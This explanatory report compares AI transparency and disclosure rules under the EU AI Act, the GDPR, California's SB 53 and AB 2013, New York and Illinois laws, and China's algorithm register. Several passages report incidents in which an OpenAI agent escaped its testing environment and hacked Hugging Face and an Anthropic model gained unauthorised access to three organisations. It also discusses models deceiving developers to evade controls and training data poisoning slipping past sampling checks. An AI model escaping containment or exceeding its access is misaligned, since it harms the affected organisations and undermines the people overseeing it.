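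The description of the training process has the same problem. The form's sample answer, about 80 words long, describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and then trains on human preferences. With small changes, the same answer would describe many chatbots. It omits the facts that developers guard most closely, such as which tasks they rewarded and which other models they used to generate data. A 400-word answer could include some of these facts, but the developer decides how many to disclose.

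The form also appears to require less than the Act. Annex XI requires a "detailed description" of the training process, while the form calls for a "general description". Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the number of parameters, while the form gives them a range. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AI Office would receive the figure 8.0 × 10<sup>9</sup>, while a downstream provider would receive a range of 5 to 15 billion, although it could count the parameters itself because the model's weights are public. Oliver and Bommasani state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a court could still find that the form is not detailed enough.

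The precise numbers are probably the most useful to the AI Office, because it can check them against each other. Suppose a developer reports 83 billion parameters and 6.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, but only 0.6 trillion tokens of training text. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model of that size trained on that much text would have needed only 3.0 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The Office could then ask whether the developer had left half of its data out of the report. A national authority would see only a range of 50 to 100 billion parameters and a calculation count rounded to the nearest power of ten, so it could not notice the discrepancy.

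The AI Office gets this information only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary for the Office's work. Officials who receive the information must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers that follow the Code must give downstream providers the part of the form meant for them without waiting for a request, and answer further questions within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. They must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, which could be important in a lawsuit. The Code only encourages developers to consider making some or all of the form public.

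### The public summary of training content

The summary of training content is the only one of these documents that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish. It follows an AI Office template that divides data into broad categories: web-crawled data, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, users' data, synthetic data, and data from other sources. While the template was still a draft, the law firm Slaughter and May described it as a battleground between developers, who had become more reluctant to disclose their data, and copyright owners, who wanted to know whether that data included their work.

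The final version, from July 2025, is a compromise. For text from the web, developers must name the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content they took from each, and smaller companies may name fewer. Those domains probably supplied most of the text, but a novelist's own website would seldom be among them. If she found a pirate library's domain on the list, she would have good reason to suspect that the developer had copied her books, but the summary would not tell her which files it took. She would need the data itself, or a court order, to be sure.

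Even this limited document is often missing. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026) reports that many developers had provided only sketchy information about their training data, or none. Some may have been within their rights, because developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The later deadline does not cover newer models, and companies replace models so often that it will soon matter little.

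### The exemption for open-source models

A developer of an open-source model does not have to prepare the regulators' file or the information for downstream providers, but like every other developer, it must still produce the copyright policy and the public summary. To qualify for this exemption, it must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it. Meta's Llama models may well not qualify, because their licence requires the largest companies to ask for permission.

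The exemption treats a released component (Level 3) as a substitute for design documentation (Level 2). This makes sense for some of the contents, since anyone with the weights can count the parameters and measure how the model performs. But the weights don't reveal the energy used, the training method or the sources of the data, and an exempt developer has no duty to document these for regulators. Open-weight developers already tend to describe their architecture well and their data badly, so the exemption removes the documentation duty where outsiders most need it. The main argument for it is that small non-commercial projects might otherwise stop releasing models in Europe. A narrower exemption could have spared them most of the paperwork while still requiring a short section on the data and energy.

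The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those with capabilities so advanced that failures could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Their developers must complete the full documentation, however openly they release the models. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. By the same rule of thumb as before, a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

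It must also add three items to the file: its methods and results for evaluating the model, its measures for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and for adapting the model, and, where relevant, a description of how the system's software components fit together. The last item would help with a product like GPT-5, in which a router chooses between models. The other two are mostly conduct reporting, so the law requires more Level 1 information about more dangerous models, but still no Level 4 information.

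### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they meet them.

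Signing the code does not indicate how open a company is with the public. IBM and Mistral both signed it, but IBM had the highest score in the Transparency Index and Mistral had one of the lowest. This is unsurprising, because the code lets a company send nearly everything to a regulator without disclosing anything to the public.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can now request documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

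The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before August but thinks it now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. The channel for downstream providers could be important, since a company that builds on a model is often the first to notice errors in its documentation.

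Most of the questions were about developers' conduct. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores the first request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

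Two of the recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. The requests Euronews reported are probably the August ones rather than a new round, because Virkkunen described the same subjects. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all. One possible difficulty is that an agent in a developer's own test may run on a model the developer has not yet put on the market.

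Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. So far the known steps are requests for information, the mildest of the Office's powers. They are clearer evidence that the Office reads what companies send than of what it will do about a bad answer.

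### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

The nurse whose loan application failed would not receive any of this paperwork. Her rights under the AI Act come from its rules on high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, if a bank bases a decision on the output of such a system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank must provide these explanations, although the software company knows the model better.

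Article 13 is supposed to close that gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough that the companies using them can interpret the output. Developers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The software company would have to explain the score well enough for the bank to use it properly, but would not have to explain every calculation.

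Articles 13 and 86 now have different start dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Article 13 to December 2, 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators cited delays in technical standards as a reason. They did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026 under the general rule in *Article 113*. Read literally, this means that until December 2027 the bank may owe the nurse an explanation, even though its supplier has no duty under the Act to make that explanation possible.

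A bank would have two good counterarguments. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it could claim that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. It could also point to a transitional rule, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A loan model that the bank bought in 2026 might therefore escape for as long as the bank keeps it. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

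Much then depends on what "design" means. Suppose the software company retrains the model every year on the latest loans. The architecture and training method stay the same, but all 21 weights change, and the nurse might get a different answer. The retrained model is the same system if "design" means the plan, but a new one if it means what the model computes. The amending regulation does not settle which meaning applies.

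Even when Article 86 clearly applies, it may add little. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that an equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The GDPR right covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, while Article 86 covers decisions made on the basis of a system's output. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this difference in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 would still help someone whose loan officer treated the score as one consideration among several.

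### What the Court of Justice requires

The most detailed guidance on what counts as an explanation comes from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided on February 27, 2025. A customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

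The court ruled that a company can't meet its duty to explain by handing over an algorithm or by describing every step in detail, since neither would be concise and intelligible to the customer. It also held that a system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from this duty. The explanation has to cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data, because its purpose is to let that person contest the decision. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants explanations under Article 86 to meet the same test and let people challenge decisions effectively.

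The court therefore accepts an explanation shorter than a full Level 4 account, but requires it to be accurate, not just plausible. The word "actually" creates a problem for companies that explain a model by fitting a simpler one to it because, as Rudin's objection implies, some customers would receive a false account of the procedure.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Take an applicant with an income of €40,000, debts of €30,000 and two late payments. Suppose the model consists of just one neuron, which multiplies these (in tens of thousands of euros, and payments) by 0.5, −0.4 and −0.6, and the bank lends if the total is at least 0.5:

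| Change | Calculation | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.2 | −0.4 | Refused |
| No late payments | 2.0 − 1.2 − 0 | 0.8 | Approved |
| €22,500 less debt | 2.0 − 0.3 − 1.2 | 0.5 | Approved |
| €18,000 more income | 2.9 − 1.2 − 1.2 | 0.5 | Approved |

All three alternatives are true, and the bank chooses which to put in its letter. If it mentions only the income, the applicant has no reason to check whether the two late payments were theirs. An explanation should help people discover mistaken records like this, so a good letter would give every change that would have been enough on its own, at least when there are only a few.

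Companies can produce this kind of explanation even for very complex models, because it only requires running the model again with different data. With 300 inputs and 20 alternative values for each, testing every single change takes 6,000 runs. If no single change is enough, there are 44,850 pairs of inputs and almost 18 million combinations to try, which is still feasible for a fast model. Choosing changes that make sense is harder. Telling someone that they would have got the loan if they were ten years younger does not help them, unless they want to sue for discrimination.

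The method works less well when a language model makes the decision by reading, for example, a loan application and six months of bank statements. The bank could change a salary in the text and run the model again, but the answer may also vary between identical runs, so the bank would have to repeat each test many times. It would also have to decide what to vary, since the model might have reacted to a spelling mistake or the name of a shop. Asking the model to explain its decision would not be reliable either.

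If the court requires more than such comparisons, current methods could not reliably provide it for a large model. Circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts, and a bank can't leave three in four customers without an explanation. Because a model's complexity doesn't excuse the bank from explaining its decisions, the bank would have to use a model it can explain, such as a scorecard.

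### The duties by level and audience

| Duty | Level | Audience | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53 and Annex XI) | 2, with test results from Level 1 | Regulators, on request | August 2, 2025* |
| Extra documentation for models with systemic risk (Annex XI) | Mostly 1 | Regulators, on request | August 2, 2025* |
| Information for downstream providers (Article 53 and Annex XII) | 1 and part of 2 | Business customers | August 2, 2025* |
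| Summary of training content (Article 53) | 2 | Public | August 2, 2025* |
| Access to a model for evaluation | 3, if it includes the weights | AI Office | August 2, 2026 |
| Instructions for high-risk systems (Article 13) | Mostly 1 | Business customers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | 1, or 4 for a tested account of the computation | The person affected | August 2, 2026, on a literal reading |
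| Information about the logic of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | 1, or 4 for a tested account of the computation | The person affected | May 25, 2018 |

\* August 2, 2027 for models already on the market before August 2, 2025.

The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", question their staff, and appoint independent experts and auditors. These powers could take the office further into Level 4. They cover systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A company that refuses an inspection or an information request risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The regulation does not define how deep an explanation must go. OpenAI's engineers could explain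 how a router picks a model, but they might not know why the model then gave a particular answer.

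## What do American and Chinese disclosure rules make public?

American states make companies publish a good deal about their most advanced models, whereas most of what the EU requires goes to regulators. Almost all of what the states require is conduct reporting (Level 1), which covers how a company assesses a model's dangers and what it does about them. The main exception is a Californian law on training data. In China, companies tell the government a good deal about their algorithms, and the government publishes a small part of it.

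No general American law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A publicly traded company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell anyone if no data has leaked and no customer or investor has been harmed.

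### Who has to comply with SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law written for the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A model with a trillion parameters exceeds this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The European threshold for systemic risk is one-tenth as high. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier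 developers.

Outsiders can't easily check which companies SB 53 covers, because the law doesn't make them publish how much computing they used. Legislators told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends changes to the definitions, whether people other than the developer can verify who meets them. In most cases, outsiders could tell whether a company is covered even from a figure rounded to the nearest power of ten, which is what national authorities in Europe receive.

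### What companies have to publish

Every large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition does not cover biased loan decisions, regardless of how many people are denied loans.

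The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company chooses what to promise on each topic, but the law requires it to keep those promises. A company that promises to test whether every model can help with biological weapons breaks the law if it skips one, while a promise to "consider appropriate testing" would be hard to break. This gives companies a reason to promise less, though they must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

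A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework.

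None of these items concerns the architecture, the number of parameters, the training method, the data or the computing resources. SB 53 mentions model weights only in rules about theft and tampering. Some design detail may still appear in the reports. For instance, a company that filters texts about dangerous viruses out of its training data might describe the filter as a safety measure.

SB 53 lets a system card serve as the transparency report. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for example, reports at length on tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and whether it deceives people. It also explains which of the company's safety standards applies and describes some experiments on the model's internal activity. It gives a short list of general sources of training data, such as public web pages, material from third parties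 and text generated by other models. It omits the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the number of chips Anthropic used. Much of the card goes beyond what SB 53 requires, and Anthropic was publishing similar cards before the law existed, so these disclosures are only partly due to the law.

### What only the state sees

Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services two kinds of information that the public can't obtain, because both are exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers must provide summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police,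 within 24 hours. From January 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined figures on incidents.

An incident report can be short. It gives the date, why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but there is no similar rule for the logs of an agent that broke into another company's computers, though investigators would probably need those logs more.

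The law did not cover the first prominent case of this kind, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

The definitions show how it could happen. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that gets round the controls by finding a gap in them may not have deceived anyone, so this category may not cover it.

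*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill became law, lists the changes legislators made to a broader earlier draft to meet objections. They limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made the assessments of internal use confidential instead of public.

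### Redactions and penalties

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. But only the company itself describes its redactions, whereas METR could comment independently on the redactions in its assessment of Anthropic.

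SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This ban will be hard to apply to accurate but unhelpful statements, such as Anthropic's August claim about the speed of its research.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company must publish the seven basic items and report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

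### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists some of the requirements that SB 53 dropped, including annual outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and safety requirements that applied before training began. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

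The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, makes the argument most fully in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that because AI changes so quickly, governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies also know far more about their models than officials do. Under the proposed approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence and checks their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), Singer and Phillips-Robins had already called SB 53 a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence.

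John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Mandatory transparency also makes safety commitments enforceable, whereas before SB 53 a company that dropped a published commitment risked only embarrassment.

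The argument depends on checking, which is the weaker half of SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to test a model, and the audit requirement was dropped. The state relies heavily on whistleblowers. Companies may not punish employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but these protections cover only staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Another California law protects employees more generally when they report violations. Someone who trains models and notices something odd might not be sure which rules apply.

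The Carnegie report identifies three things California still has to do. It needs a stronger system of evaluators, because outsiders can't verify much if few of them have the skills and access. It has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, since the Hugging Face case suggests the rules don't yet require this. And it has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and might then improve itself very quickly.

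SB 53 is poorly suited to this last problem. It requires a transparency report only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to others, so a model used only for the company's own research needs no report. The public wouldn't learn of such a model unless the company chose to mention it. The state would get a summary every three months, which could be a long time if research were accelerating sharply.

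Some members of the group behind the Carnegie report now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject unusually well, but readers may want to keep these ties in mind when the report calls SB 53 a "critical first step".

Another criticism is that the whole approach doesn't give governments the power to act. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a government that learns of an imminent catastrophe needs legal authority to respond. California's officials can forward an incident report to the federal government or other agencies, but SB 53 doesn't let them stop a company from running a model. Ananny and Crawford raised the same objection to transparency in general, and it is strong here because a catastrophe may leave no time to pass a new law.

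### What New York and Illinois add

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments brought the law close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies must still report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the law creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

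Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

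*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits will check every year whether companies follow their own frameworks. New York removed a similar requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. Most of the technology lobby also opposed the Illinois requirement, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

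Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI startups, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. This objection is weak because the law doesn't cover startups. Its thresholds closely follow California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and most companies with $500 million in revenue have lawyers. Kudon argued more convincingly that companies had hoped all three states would use the same framework, and that every departure makes compliance harder.

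This kind of audit improves on SB 53 because someone outside the company looks at the evidence, but the auditor checks it against the company's own promises. A developer that promises 20 tests before each release and runs 19 would fail, while one that promises two and runs both would pass, even though the first tested its model far more thoroughly. The auditor's finding is therefore useful only to people who also read the framework. The audits also leave Illinois at Level 1, because an auditor can check whether the tests took place without explaining how the model works.

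### California's law on training data

Unlike SB 53, California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and has no threshold for computing or revenue. Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) note in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. The law does not apply to the nurse's loan model, which produces a score rather than text or images.

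The information falls into 12 categories, but the law asks only for a "high-level summary". The right-hand column below gives invented answers, to show how little a developer might try to get away with:

| Category | A minimal answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public websites, business partners and users |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They teach the model to use language |
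| Number of data points, in general ranges | More than a trillion tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images and code |
| Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data | Yes, some of it |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Some of them |
| Whether they include personal information | Yes |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Removal of duplicates, to improve quality |
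| When the data were collected | From 2015, and still continuing |
| When the developer first used the datasets | 2024 |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

A novelist who read these answers would learn that the model was trained on some copyrighted works, which she could have guessed. The European summary is more useful because it at least names the most heavily used web domains.

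The published statements are not much more specific. OpenAI's describes data from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers, as its system cards already did. A developer can write such a statement without naming a book or a website. Nobody can be sure whether it satisfies the law until a court decides.

Enforcement is also uncertain. According to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own and has no explicit exemption for trade secrets. Sharron and colleagues think plaintiffs or the state might enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful business practices.

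xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. That ruling kept AB 2013 in force without finally deciding whether it is constitutional.

Answers like those in the table seem unlikely to reveal trade secrets. But xAI's complaint is more reasonable if the state could demand much fuller answers, and without an exemption for trade secrets, companies can't be certain that it won't. A clearer law might suit both sides, for example one that requires companies to name their major sources but explicitly lets them withhold the proportions in which they mix them.

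### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could extend these duties to the whole country or replace them with weaker ones. On September 24, 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, announced an AI transparency bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports that the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Companies have no duties under the bill unless Congress passes it.

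In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, the same senators called model cards and system cards the closest thing AI models have to nutrition labels, which suggests what they have in mind. But system cards are harder to compare than nutrition labels, which all give the same quantities in the same units. Neither SB 53 nor the measures modeled on it specify which tests a company reports or how it scores them.

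A bill in the House of Representatives, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would direct the FTC to make developers publish design information about their models, including information about training data and algorithms. It was referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the disclosures would include the computing power used to train and run a model. Companies that build on another developer's model would have to link to that developer's disclosures and add their own for any significant retraining. This would help business customers, who often can't tell which facts about a model still hold after someone has modified it.

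Other senators want more than disclosure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so the effect on transparency would depend on whether Congress kept something like the published frameworks. If it didn't, the public could get less information even as the government supervised companies more strictly.

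### China's algorithm register

Since March 1, 2022, China has required companies to file information about their algorithms with the government. The rule first covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos people see, and applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching such a service, a company must give the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, its name, the service's form and field, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report, and the text it proposes to make public. The self-assessment covers the algorithm's data and models, how staff can intervene in its results, and the risks and safeguards. It therefore combines Levels 1 and 2, much as the European documentation form does.

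The public sees far less. An entry in the register gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, a filing number and a short description. According to ByteDance's entry for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, the algorithm recommends posts and videos using people's past behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and comments. Users can't tell from this whether likes count more than viewing time. Twitter's 2023 release was much more informative because the company also published how much each kind of reaction counted.

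Generative AI services have had additional duties since August 15, 2023. If they could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots, their providers must carry out a security assessment as well as file the algorithm. A technical document from February 2024 sets out what the assessment involves:

- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
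- The company asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

These requirements are more precise than those in the American state laws, which let companies choose their own tests and pass marks. But much of the testing concerns content the government forbids, including political content, so a high score partly reflects compliance with those restrictions. The checks on data also find common problems better than rare ones. If somebody had planted 250 harmful documents among a billion, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them.

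China's regulator publishes a list of the generative AI services that have completed the process, and by the end of 2024 it had 302 entries. The list names each service and its company but doesn't include test results, so someone choosing between two listed chatbots can see that both passed but not which did better.

### Does any of these rules require an explanation of the model?

When officials inspect a generative AI service, Chinese rules require the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and the mechanism of its algorithm. "Mechanism" could mean either the procedure used to train the model or the procedure the model learned. Since no company could fully explain what a large language model has learned, officials presumably accept a description of the design.

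China's data protection law also lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, as the GDPR does in Europe. A company could try to meet this requirement by describing the main factors in a decision, without testing that description against the model. The American rules in the table have no comparable requirement, and a developer could comply with all of them without examining its model's internal workings.

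| Rule | Level | Audience | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework and transparency report | 1 | Public, with redactions | January 1, 2026 |
| SB 53: incident reports and summaries on internal use | 1 | State government | January 1, 2026 |
| AB 2013: summary of training data | 2 | Public | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act: safety framework and incident reports | 1 | Public for the framework, state government for incidents | January 1, 2027 |
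| Illinois: safety framework and incident reports | 1 | Public for the framework, state government for incidents | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois: annual audit | 1 | Independent auditor | Law takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Senate transparency bill | Probably 1 | Probably the public | Proposal |
| House bill on foundation models | 2 | Public | Proposal |
| China: register entry | 1 and a little of 2 | Public | March 1, 2022 |
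| China: algorithm self-assessment | 1 and 2 | Regulator | March 1, 2022 |
| China: security assessment of generative AI | 1 and part of 2 | Regulator | August 15, 2023 |
| China: explanation of data and algorithm during an inspection | 2, or 4 on the most demanding reading | Regulator | August 15, 2023 |
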